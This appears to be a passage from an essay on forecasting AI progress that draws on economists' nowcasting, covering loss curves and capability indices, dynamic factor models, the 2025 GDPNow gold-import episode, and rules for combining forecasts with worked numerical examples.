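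*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which allows a partial comparison. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports the view that OpenAI was catching up. It also suggests that reinforcement learning does not account for all of Anthropic's progress, since it does not affect the base model's loss. But larger models or better data could also have lowered the loss, so the curve is weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

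Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that 22-point gain equals about 19 months of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

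According to Lorica, Anthropic also sees two problems with a limit on pretraining. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the intervening time to find better ways to train models. For example, a company could keep a base model just above the limit and add the missing abilities in later training. The measure might then stop tracking capability just as regulators began to rely on it.

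The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index did so at the same time. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from a preliminary note by METR researchers. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, which both indices allow. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss. The balance between better prediction and better use of output seems to have shifted between OpenAI's models, so a break in one need not produce a break in overall capability.

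Loss has remained useful to forecasters while many benchmarks have saturated, which is its great advantage. Its main weakness is that it has no threshold marking when a milestone will be reached. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such a prediction, forecasters can't use even a perfectly steady trend in loss to date Automated Coder or any other milestone. Losses measured on different companies' data also aren't directly comparable, so for now the series is best for finding changes of pace within one company.

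### A checklist

A forecaster can run the following checks on any extrapolation:

- Swap the metric for another that measures similar abilities.
- Drop the newest model and fit the trend again.
- Replace the straight line with a curve that predicts recent data about as well.
- Split the data by company.
- Report the range of dates, and say which check moved the date most.

The table applies these checks to the time an index would take to gain 20 or 60 points. The first row uses Epoch AI's trend for the whole industry.

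| Check | Points a year | Time to gain 20 points | Time to gain 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's best ECI scores | 14 | 17 months | 51 months |
| Curve changed: the pace rises by two points a year | 14 at first | 16 months | 41 months |
| Split by company: Anthropic since Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 13 months | 38 months |
| Newest model dropped: the same without Fable 5 | 16 | 15 months | 45 months |
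| Metric swapped: Anthropic's AECI | 29 | 8 months | 25 months |

The AECI figure is the recent trend that dprkay gives from METR's chart, and the comparison assumes that a point on the AECI about equals a point on the ECI. Changing the metric has the largest effect whether the target is 20 or 60 points away. The choice of curve hardly matters at 20 points but shifts the date by ten months at 60, so it deserves more attention when the target is far away.

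The forecaster should choose the checks before seeing the results, as Epoch AI did with its six-month test, to avoid being tempted to add variations until one gives the expected date. The resulting range is not a confidence interval, because the rows share many models and could all be wrong together if benchmark scores stopped tracking the ability that the target needs.

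## Combining indicators as economists do to estimate current growth

Swapping metrics and curves gives a forecaster a range of dates, but it doesn't show how much weight each indicator deserves. Economists face a similar problem every quarter when they estimate the current growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. The official figure comes late, and the early evidence conflicts. A nowcast is an estimate of a quantity's current value made before the official figure exists.

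### What economists know, and when

The United States publishes its first estimate of GDP about four weeks after a quarter ends. Dozens of partial series come out in the meantime, on different days and at different frequencies. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, list the delays for January 2011:

| Series | Frequency | Publication, relative to the end of the period |
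|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Fed business survey | Monthly | 10 days before |
| Consumer confidence | Monthly | 5 days before |
| Employment | Monthly | 7 days after |
| Industrial production | Monthly | 14 days after |
| GDP | Quarterly | 28 days after |
| Imports and exports | Monthly | 43 days after |

On any given day, some series therefore run up to the current month and others stop a month or two earlier. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) calls this the "jagged edge" of the data and presents a model that can handle it for about 200 US series, which arrive in 35 releases a month.

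An early series can be more useful than a better one that arrives later. In one study, the group of releases containing the Philadelphia survey reduced uncertainty about GDP more than any other. Industrial production measures output directly, but it hardly helped because earlier releases had already provided most of the same information.

### One hidden factor behind many series

A separate coefficient for each of 200 series would require far more data than exist. But economic series tend to rise and fall together, so economists assume that a few unobserved common factors drive them all. This is a dynamic factor model. With a single factor, it consists of two equations:

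x_it = λ_i f_t + e_it

f_t = φ f_(t−1) + u_t

Here x_it is the value of series i in month t, measured from the series' average, and f_t is the factor, roughly the state of the economy. The loading λ_i (lambda) is how strongly the series responds to the factor, and e_it is the variation specific to that series, including measurement error. In the second equation, φ (phi) is the share of the factor that persists into the next month, and u_t is the part of the factor that is new in month t.

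Suppose the factor is 2 this month and φ is 0.8. The model then predicts a factor of 1.6 next month. It predicts a value of 0.8 for a series with a loading of 0.5, and 4.8 for a series with a loading of 3.

Giannone and his co-authors fill the gaps at the jagged edge by treating a missing number as one with an infinitely large error, so it gets no weight. The series that have arrived determine the factor. If none has arrived, the second equation predicts the factor from its value the month before.

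The model can also handle data of different frequencies by linking a quarterly figure to a monthly factor. A quarter's growth compares the average of three months with the average of the previous three, so it is approximately a weighted average of five monthly growth rates, with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9.

Economists can estimate the loadings from how the series move together, without using GDP. To turn the factor into a nowcast, Giannone and colleagues then fit another equation, GDP growth = α + β × factor, which requires a history of official GDP figures.

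The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses a larger version, which Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) describe in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*. The model uses 35 series, including GDP, with data since 1985. One factor affects every series, while others affect only groups such as surveys, prices or the labour market. A separate trend lets the economy's long-run growth rate drift slowly.

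### Updating by surprise

The model predicts every series, not only GDP, so economists can compare each new number with what the model expected. The nowcast then changes by

revision = weight × (published value − expected value)

The term in brackets is the surprise, so even a strong number leaves the estimate unchanged if it matches the prediction. If several numbers are released together, their contributions add up. On 20 January 2023, for example, retail sales and industrial production were weaker than the New York Fed's model had predicted, and its estimate for the quarter fell.

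To apply this to AI, suppose a forecaster wants to know how many points a year a capability index is currently gaining. Previous data suggest 15, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of 4. A new set of test results implies 25, with a standard deviation of 6. The weight on the new results is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the existing estimate divided by the sum of both variances, which is 16 / (16 + 36), or 0.31. A second set of results, independent of the first, then implies 12, with a standard deviation of 3.

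| Step | Expected | Reading | Surprise | Weight | New estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 15 | 25 | +10 | 0.31 | 18.1 | 3.3 |
| Second reading | 18.1 | 12 | −6.1 | 0.55 | 14.7 | 2.2 |

The second reading gets a larger weight than the first because its error is half as large, even though the forecaster is already more confident when it arrives. The two readings conflict sharply, but the final estimate is almost the same as the original one and much more certain.

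That result depends on the errors being independent. If the two sets of results share some tests, or come from models with similar training, both may be too high or too low for the same reason. The table shows the best estimate for three degrees of error correlation:

| Correlation between the two errors | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

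At a correlation of 0.5, the first reading is equivalent to the second with extra noise added, so it gets no weight once the second is available. At 0.8 its weight is negative, because a reading as high as 25 suggests that the shared error is positive and so even 12 is probably too high. The forecaster has to know the correlation to decide whether the high reading should raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

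### The gold imports of 2025

In early 2025, two branches of the US central bank published nowcasts of economic growth that were nearly six percentage points apart. On 28 March, investingLive's *NY Fed GDP tracker paints a different picture* (2025) reported that the New York Fed's nowcast of annualised first-quarter growth was 2.86%, while the Atlanta Fed's, GDPNow, was −2.8%.

GDPNow's growth estimate had fallen sharply a month earlier, from 2.3% on 19 February to −1.5% on 28 February, according to Calculated Risk (2025), an economics blog. The estimated contribution of net exports (exports minus imports) went from −0.41 to −3.70 percentage points, which explains 3.3 points of the 3.8-point fall.

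Much of the increase in imports was gold. *The Switch* (Higgins, 2025) reports that US imports of one type of gold bar rose from $2.1 billion in November 2024 to $28.7 billion in January. GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. An imported car also appears in spending or inventories, so subtracting it as an import leaves GDP unchanged. Gold bars bought as an investment don't appear in either, so the official accounts largely leave them out of imports, but GDPNow included them.

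Higgins calculates that leaving out the gold would have raised the growth estimate by 3.6 points if January and February's high imports had continued in March. Gold imports in those two months averaged $22.2 billion a month above the previous quarter's level, or $266 billion at an annual rate, which is about 0.9% of GDP. Annualising a quarter's growth roughly multiplies it by four, which gives the 3.6 points. The actual correction was a little more than half as large, partly because the model's forecast for March included less gold.

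The surge was also hard to see because the main trade report classed the bars as "finished metal shapes", while its line for gold stayed low. Pendered (2025), in *GDPNow*, says the nowcast was among the first economic models to draw broad public attention to the gold. The Atlanta Fed began publishing a gold-adjusted version in March and adopted it as the standard model at the end of April.

The New York Fed's estimate barely changed because its factor model treats a jump in imports that the other series don't share mostly as noise, whereas the Atlanta Fed's method subtracts it from GDP. Econbrowser's *Nowcast vs. Nowcast* (2025) explains that New York estimates growth from the top down, while Atlanta adds up forecasts of consumption, investment, trade and the other parts of GDP.

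The official first estimate was −0.3%. The table compares it with the last nowcasts, using the New York figure from the blog MishTalk (2025):

| Nowcast | Final estimate | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GDPNow, standard | −2.7% | −2.4 |
| GDPNow, adjusted for gold | −1.5% | −1.2 |
| New York Fed | 2.6% | +2.9 |

Gold explained only part of the forecast error. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins, 2025) finds that the largest error in either version of GDPNow came from inventories. The model forecast that they would add 0.3 percentage points to growth, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, put the figure at 2.25. The BEA had used judgement to adjust its March inventory data for the imports, so the official figure is also partly an estimate.

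Averaging the standard GDPNow estimate with New York's would have given almost exactly zero, closer to the actual figure than either estimate. But correcting GDPNow for gold would have moved the average to 0.6%, further from the actual figure. The two original errors happened to cancel, so this quarter is weak evidence about whether averaging is a good method.

### Two measures of the same output

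The money someone spends on a product becomes somebody else's income. Gross domestic income (GDI), the total of wages, profits and other income from production, should therefore equal GDP, but statisticians calculate the two from different sources and get different results. For the fourth quarter of 2024, BEA (2025) put GDI growth at a booming 5.2%, whereas Quartz's *The U.S. economy contracted sharply to start 2025* (2025) gives an ordinary 2.4% for GDP. For the next quarter, the second official estimate put both at −0.2%, before a revision lowered GDP growth to −0.5%.

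The BEA also publishes a simple average, which would be 3.8% for the fourth quarter. The economist Borağan Aruoba and colleagues developed a more elaborate combination, GDPplus, which the Philadelphia Fed publishes. They treat true growth as a hidden factor and GDP and GDI as two noisy readings of it. In their model, true growth also depends on its own past values, as in the second equation of the dynamic factor model. Suppose earlier quarters suggest growth of 2.5% with an error of 2 percentage points, and GDP and GDI each have an independent error of 1.5 points. The combined estimate is then 3.5%, a little below the simple average because it also includes the lower estimate from earlier quarters.

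GDP and GDI share some source data, so their errors may be correlated, but the two series alone are not enough to estimate how strongly. Aruoba et al. show that adding a third series, such as the unemployment rate, can help to estimate this correlation.

The method suits GDP and GDI because an accounting identity guarantees that they have the same true value, so any difference between the estimates must be error. AI forecasters have a few pairs like this, such as two estimates of one company's revenue under the same accounting rules. But the ECI and METR's time horizons measure different mixtures of skills, so a method that treats the difference between them as error would average out real differences in capability.

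### How accurate nowcasts are

Nowcasts beat simple benchmarks, but only for the very near future. Giannone and colleagues compared their model and a survey of professional forecasters with a naive forecast that growth would always equal its past average. The table shows each forecast's squared errors from 1995 to 2004 divided by the naive forecast's, so a number below 1 means it was more accurate than the naive forecast.

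| Quarter being forecast | Factor model | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Next | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Two ahead | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| Four ahead | 1.18 | 1.36 |

Even for the current quarter, a 9% lower squared error means the typical error was only about 5% smaller. These forecasts were made early in the quarter's second month, and accuracy improved as more data arrived. For any later quarter, the naive forecast did better than both the model and the professionals. Bańbura and colleagues report that other studies also find substantial gains only at very short horizons.

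Before the pandemic, according to Higgins, GDPNow was moderately less accurate than professional forecasters two and a half months ahead of the official release, and about as accurate in the last month. Since 2021 it has been slightly more accurate than the professional consensus, though Higgins attributes this partly to luck, because its errors in forecasting the parts of GDP cancelled out.

A dynamic factor model does not always give the best nowcast. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of Singapore's GDP, found that several other models and combinations of models predicted significantly better than a dynamic factor model. They also beat two simple benchmarks, a random walk and a regression on recent growth.

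All of these models are estimated from past data, so they can fail badly when conditions change, as they did in the pandemic. The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021 because the data had become too volatile, and relaunched it in 2023 with a model that can detect outliers. Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the new model would have predicted for the second quarter of 2020. In early May, after terrible employment figures, it would have put annualised growth at −143%, which is impossible because an economy cannot lose more than all of its output. Its final estimate was about −36%, compared with an official first figure of −32.9%.

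The model's 68% interval was never much wider than 6.5 points that quarter, while its central estimate moved by more than 100 points. The interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if the model is right, so it was a poor guide to how far the estimate could move. After the pandemic, the typical error of the final nowcast was about 2.8 points, up from 1.1 before it, and data arriving in the last two months of the process barely reduced that error.

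### What carries over to AI

Data on AI have a jagged edge too. Benchmark scores often appear on the day of a model's release, METR's time horizons come later, companies disclose revenue irregularly, and estimates of training compute may take months. A forecaster who uses only complete data has to ignore the newest models. With a factor model, the forecaster can use the data that are available and give missing data no weight until they arrive.

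The ECI already does part of this, since it is a one-factor model that handles missing scores. But it estimates the capability of each AI model rather than the state of the field each month, and it has no equation linking one month to the next. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the ECI with four capabilities and adds uncertainty intervals, which a forecaster needs to set the weights.

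Accounting for surprises may be the most useful habit to borrow, since it requires no statistical software. Before each release, the forecaster writes down the expected number. METR's November estimate for the best time horizons was about 40 hours. Someone who started from 12 hours in February and expected a doubling every four months would have predicted 57 hours by November. The result was half a doubling lower, which was a reason to slow the forecast. Someone who expected a doubling every seven months would have predicted 29 hours and should have sped the forecast up. Both should have made only small changes, because METR had changed its tasks and the February figure was very uncertain.

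Recording surprises also guards against counting the same evidence twice. If a company announces a higher coding score and METR then reports a longer horizon for the same model, the forecaster should already have raised the expected horizon after the first result, so only the difference between the reported and expected horizons is new evidence.

Forecasters can predict the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher either top-down, using the common pace of many indicators, or bottom-up, by forecasting coding, research judgement and computing power separately. If most of the available tests measure coding, a top-down factor model will treat slow progress in research judgement as noise in one series. That is a serious mistake if the milestone requires judgement, because the date then depends on the slowest necessary skill. A bottom-up forecast avoids this mistake but depends heavily on measuring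 every part correctly, as GDPNow's forecast depended on measuring imports correctly in the gold episode.

Finally, predicting when AI will reach a given level requires estimating how long the current pace will last, as well as nowcasting that pace. Suppose an index has usually gained 14 points a year and the nowcast is 18. If the faster pace lasts, the index will gain 60 points in 40 months instead of 51. If half of the extra pace disappears each quarter, the index gains only about two additional points in total, and reaching 60 still takes 50 months. In the factor model, φ determines how quickly such a burst fades. The New York Fed can separate temporary movements from changes in the long-run trend because it has data from several recessions and recoveries. AI has had one clear change of pace, in 2024, and a disputed one since late 2025.

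### What AI forecasters lack

The biggest difference is that no statistical office will ever publish the true pace of AI progress for a given quarter. Economists can check each nowcast against the official GDP figure within weeks, and Giannone and colleagues could learn from past figures how growth relates to their factors. AI forecasters can still estimate a common factor from the way indicators move together, but they can't learn how that factor relates to a milestone such as Automated Coder, which will happen only once. Adding more indicators doesn't solve this. If nine of ten indicators measure coding, the common factor will mostly be coding ability, even if the forecaster wants to predict something else.

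The series are also short. The New York Fed has about 150 quarters of data, while only nine quarters have passed since the first reasoning models came out. A model with one factor and ten indicators requires estimating ten loadings and ten error sizes, and the indicators' errors can be correlated in 45 pairs. If a forecaster measures a correlation of 0.5 from 12 observations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. In the worked example, the high reading should raise the estimate at some correlations in that range and lower it at others.

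AI developers also try to do well on the indicators by choosing training tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, whereas factories don't raise their output to improve the Philadelphia Fed's survey. A factor model relies on the peculiarities of individual series cancelling out, and they won't if the same training raises many scores at once. The average of ten readings, each with an error of 6 points, has an error of 1.9 points if the errors are independent. If the correlation between every pair of errors is 0.5, the average has an error of 4.4 points, and adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't bring it below 4.2.

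Missing data are a subtler problem. Statistical agencies publish their figures on a fixed calendar, whether the news is good or bad, so whether a figure is missing doesn't depend on its value. But an AI company can leave out a disappointing score. Suppose a new model gains five points on average across ten benchmarks, with a standard deviation of three points between them. If the company publishes only the best five results, the average gain will appear to be about seven points. A statistical model that treats the other five as missing by chance won't correct this overestimate. Independent evaluators who decide in advance which tests to run and always publish the results would help more than a better statistical model.

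No organisation appears to publish a true nowcast of AI progress, with weights estimated from data and a record of how far each new result differed from its forecast. The closest attempt may be Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*, which found a faster pace when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Suppose all seven were at 100% of the predicted pace and the other eight at 55%. The average across predictions would be 76%, but if compute were one of five categories, the average across categories would be 64%.

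They chose the category average because they consider compute less central than direct signs of capability. This is reasonable, but no data can confirm it yet. Lifland and colleagues also use judgement to weight the three indicators in their forecast of Automated Coder. They give coding uplift the most weight because they find it easier to say how much uplift the milestone requires, and because uplift's growth looks closer to exponential as effective compute increases. They acknowledge that time horizons are easier to measure.

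AI forecasters could work more like economists if they chose a slow, expensive measurement to use in place of the official growth figure. For example, an evaluator could rerun the same confidential sample of real work tasks every six months, and forecasters could use benchmark scores, usage and revenue to predict each result in advance. They would then learn how much weight to give each early indicator, and whether their nowcast is more accurate than assuming that success rates keep rising at their average pace. Collecting even ten results would take several years. The weights would also apply only to that kind of work, so a forecaster would still have to judge how much of that work the forecast target involves.

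## Combining separate forecasts into one distribution

A forecaster may have several forecasts of the same AI milestone, such as one from time horizons, one from coding uplift and one from a panel of experts, but no way to learn weights from past outcomes. To combine the forecasts, the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each one and what to average. The choice of what to average can move the combined date by more than five years.

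### The best weights for two forecasts

Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose the weights. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

Suppose that neither forecast is systematically too high or too low. Their errors have standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and a correlation of ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets the rest, the variance of the combined error is

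w²σ1² + (1 − w)²σ2² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ1σ2

The variance is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

2wσ1² − 2(1 − w)σ2² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσ1σ2 = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight on the first forecast:

w1 = (σ2² − ρσ1σ2) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

The table applies this to forecasts with error variances of 1 and 4. The last three columns give the variance of the combined error, for comparison with the better forecast's error variance of 1.

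| Correlation | Best weight on the better forecast | Best weights | Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 2.05 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the better forecast gets a weight of 1.33 and the worse one gets −0.33. The worse forecast tends to be wrong in the same direction as the better one, but by 1.6 times as much. So if the better forecast is 2030 and the worse one is 2033, the gap suggests that both are too late. The best combination is 1.33 × 2030 − 0.33 × 2033, or 2029, which is earlier than either. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.5 here.

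The formula is hard to use because a dozen past errors give only a very rough estimate of the correlation. As the correlation rises from −0.1 to 0.8, the range in the earlier example, the best weight on the worse forecast falls from 22% to −33%.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A plain average of forecasts often does better than weights estimated from past errors. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, forecast economic growth with up to 73 predictors per country. The individual predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a simple benchmark based on past growth, but combinations of them often beat it. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, depended least on each predictor's recent performance. Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory a method that uses more information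 should do better.

Equal weighting has continued to perform well. *Forecast combinations*, a 2022 review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, reports that an equally weighted combination came third for yearly series in the M4 competition, in which entrants forecast 100,000 series. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes optimal weights as performing poorly.

The usual explanation is that estimated weights have errors of their own. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported this with simulations, and Claeskens and co-authors worked out the theory. If the error in the weight is independent of the forecasts, it adds this amount to the variance of the combined error:

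variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

Suppose two uncorrelated forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the first is 0.6, which gives a combined variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the best weight exactly would reduce the variance by only 0.025. If the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.1, the added variance is 0.01 times the variance of the difference between the forecasts (2.5), or 0.025, which cancels the gain. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 takes about 24 past pairs of errors, and nobody has that many resolved forecasts of comparable AI milestones from the same two methods.

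As Wang and colleagues point out, this explanation works only when the best weights would improve little on equal weights. With error variances of 1 and 4, a handful of past errors would be enough for estimated weights to beat equal weights, and equal weights would do worse than the better forecast alone. When errors are uncorrelated, a plain average of two forecasts beats the better one only if the worse one's variance is less than three times as large. A forecaster should therefore drop clearly inferior forecasts before averaging the rest.

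In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) attribute the puzzle largely to how researchers produce and compare combinations. The usual tests have little power to detect a real advantage, so a plain average can appear to be as good as a better method. Frazier and colleagues show that more efficient ways of estimating the combination can avoid this problem. Their approach helps economists who have long data series, but forecasters of AI milestones lack that kind of track record.

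Smith and Wallis's results support a commonly recommended compromise between equal and optimal weights, which is to weight each forecast by the inverse of its error variance and ignore the correlations. In the table, this always gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It is somewhat less accurate than optimal weights when the errors are correlated, but much more accurate than equal weights at every correlation shown. For an AI milestone, even the variances are a matter of judgement, so I would make only a rough distinction, such as giving one forecast double weight.

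### How many independent forecasts there are

Shared errors limit how much any average can achieve. If n forecasts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five indicators with an error correlation of 0.7 provide as much information as 5 / 3.8, or about 1.3, independent ones. Twenty are equivalent to about 1.4, and adding more can never raise the total above 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. Clemen and Winkler (1985) proved in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that, in general, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

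Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, questioned the assumption that different climate models provide independent information. They tested how well 24 models simulated the twentieth-century climate, estimated the effective number of models in two ways, and found it to be much smaller than 24. Models from the same research centre were alike, but all the models also had some errors in common. Treating them as independent could therefore make climate predictions overconfident.

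AI indicators probably have the same problem, because they cover many of the same models and experts rely on them too.

Grouping similar forecasts before averaging recovers much of the lost accuracy. Suppose a forecaster has the five correlated indicators and a sixth that is equally accurate but independent of them, perhaps a record of real work:

| Method | Weight on the sixth indicator | Effective number |
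|---|---|---|
| Average all six equally | 17% | 1.8 |
| Average the five, then average the result with the sixth | 50% | 2.3 |
| Best possible weights | 43% | 2.3 |

The second method comes very close to the best possible result. The forecaster only has to recognise which indicators belong together and doesn't have to estimate any correlations.

### Averaging probabilities, dates or densities

Weights alone don't determine the answer when each forecast is a probability distribution. Suppose forecast A is a normal distribution centred on the start of 2028 with a standard deviation of one year, and forecast B is centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of five years. Each gets half the weight. (Real forecasts would give no probability to dates that have already passed, but normal distributions keep the arithmetic simple.)

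A linear pool averages the probabilities that the two forecasts assign to the event happening by a given date. The probability of the event happening by 2030 is 97.7% under A and 2.3% under B. The average is 50%, so the combined median is 2030.

In quantile averaging, the forecaster picks a probability and averages the dates at which the two forecasts reach it. One reaches 50% in 2028 and the other in 2040, so the combined median is 2034.

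A logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasts' densities, which describe how likely each date is relative to the others. The forecaster first raises each density to the power of its forecast's weight, then rescales the product so that the total probability is 100%. With normal distributions and equal weights, the pooled median is the average of the central dates, each weighted by the inverse of its forecast's variance. The inverse variances are 1 for A and 1/25 for B, so the median is 2028 + 12 × 0.04 / 1.04, or about 2028.5.

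| Rule | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Standard deviation | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2027.1 | 2030.0 | 2044.2 | 7.0 years | 50% |
| Quantile averaging | 2030.2 | 2034.0 | 2037.8 | 3.0 years | 9% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2026.7 | 2028.5 | 2030.2 | 1.4 years | 87% |

These forecasts differ widely, although their inputs and weights are the same. Most of the difference comes from A's narrow range. If A's standard deviation were four years instead of one, the medians would be 2033.3, 2034 and 2032.7. Before choosing a rule, a forecaster should therefore check whether A's range should be so narrow. Ranges from extrapolations are often too narrow because they include the error in the trend but not in the threshold.

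The linear pool treats disagreement between forecasts as uncertainty, so it makes sense when A and B come from rival theories and the forecaster doesn't know which is right. *Combining Forecasts* (Wallis, 2011) gives its variance as the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the central dates. In the example this is 13 + 36 = 49, so the standard deviation is seven years. The extra width helps if the individual forecasters are overconfident; otherwise it makes the combined forecast too vague.

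Quantile averaging suits forecasters who use similar methods and evidence but make different estimates. The average is then a compromise that keeps the shape of the originals, so averaging two normal distributions produces another normal distribution. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) show that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool and always a lower variance. They compared the two rules on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, and recommended averaging quantiles.

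Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found across 49 studies of expert judgement that averaging quantiles gave the most informative distributions but made them less statistically accurate. In 28 of the studies, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the stated probabilities were accurate.

If A and B both had a standard deviation of one year, quantile averaging would give a distribution centered on 2034, also with a standard deviation of one year. Most of the probability would then be close to 2034, a year both forecasters consider practically impossible. The logarithmic pool gives the same result in this case, so neither rule is safe when forecasts hardly overlap.

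Quantile averaging also works badly when the event might never happen. Suppose one forecast gives a 5% chance of "never" and another gives 30%. Above the 70% quantile, the second forecast has no date to average, so the combined chance of "never" is 30%, however little weight the second forecast has. An equally weighted linear pool gives 17.5%.

The logarithmic pool is appropriate when the forecaster trusts the stated ranges, because confident forecasts have the most influence on the result. If any forecast gives an outcome zero probability, the combined distribution does too. Wallis explains that the pool's main theoretical attraction is that the result is the same whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined.

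The order of combining and updating does matter for a linear pool. Suppose 2030 arrives and the event hasn't happened. If we combine A and B first and then rule out the earlier dates, the median moves to 2040, because almost all the remaining probability comes from B. If we rule out the earlier dates in A and B separately and then average them equally again, the median is about 2031.3. The second method gives A half the weight even though this outcome was very unlikely under A. Anyone who maintains a linear pool over time should therefore lower the weight of forecasts that gave a low probability to what happened.

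The same choice arises with single probabilities. If one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives 10%, the average probability is 5.5%. The logarithmic method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities when one has no idea which expert to trust, which is the same reasoning as for the linear pool.

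### When forecasters know different things

Averages can also be too cautious. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different forecasts is miscalibrated even if each forecast is perfectly calibrated. When a forecast is perfectly calibrated, events it gives a 75% chance happen 75% of the time.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and each of three forecasters has an independent clue that is right 75% of the time. If all three clues point to the event, each forecaster correctly gives it a 75% chance, so their average is also 75%. But each clue multiplies the odds by three, so together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 27:1, a probability of 96%. If all three forecasters had seen the same clue, the correct probability would be 75%.

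Extremizing means moving an average probability closer to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) note that it is a common way to improve simple averages, and provide a theory of when it should work. The right amount of extremizing depends on how much of the forecasters' information is private. Wang and co-authors cite later work showing that extremizing isn't always appropriate.

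For forecasts of a number or a date, Wallis describes a remedy that Granger proposed. If N forecasters share some public evidence and each also has independent private evidence, one can add up their forecasts and subtract N − 1 times the forecast based on the public evidence alone. Suppose the forecast from public evidence is 2032 and three forecasters answer 2031, 2030 and 2033. Their average is 2031.3. The corrected forecast is 2031 + 2030 + 2033 − 2 × 2032, or 2030, because their private evidence moves the date from 2032 by −1, −2 and +1 years.

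The gain in practice may be small. Wallis reports that a related correction to growth forecasts for 38 countries would have reduced the typical error by about 5%. Most AI forecasters also read the same public reports, so they have less private evidence than their number suggests, and I see little reason to make their average more extreme. METR's staff are an exception, since some of them saw data that Anthropic later redacted. An equal average of their view and those of ten people who read the public version would give the private evidence far too little weight.

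### Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is one of the largest tests of combined forecasts. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports more than 90 teams and 92 million individual predictions by May 2022. Each week, the Hub combined the latest submissions into one forecast. For most of its history, it took the median of the models' answers at each quantile, according to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. This is a form of quantile averaging that a few extreme models can't distort. In February 2021, ten months after it began collecting forecasts, the Hub added a version weighted by past performance.

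Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared the combined forecast with individual models over 79 weeks. They measured error with a score that penalises both wide intervals and outcomes outside them. The baseline was a simple model that predicted each week's deaths would match the most recent count.

| Forecast | Error relative to the baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
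|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best individual model | 0.63 | 93% |
| Second-best individual model | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |

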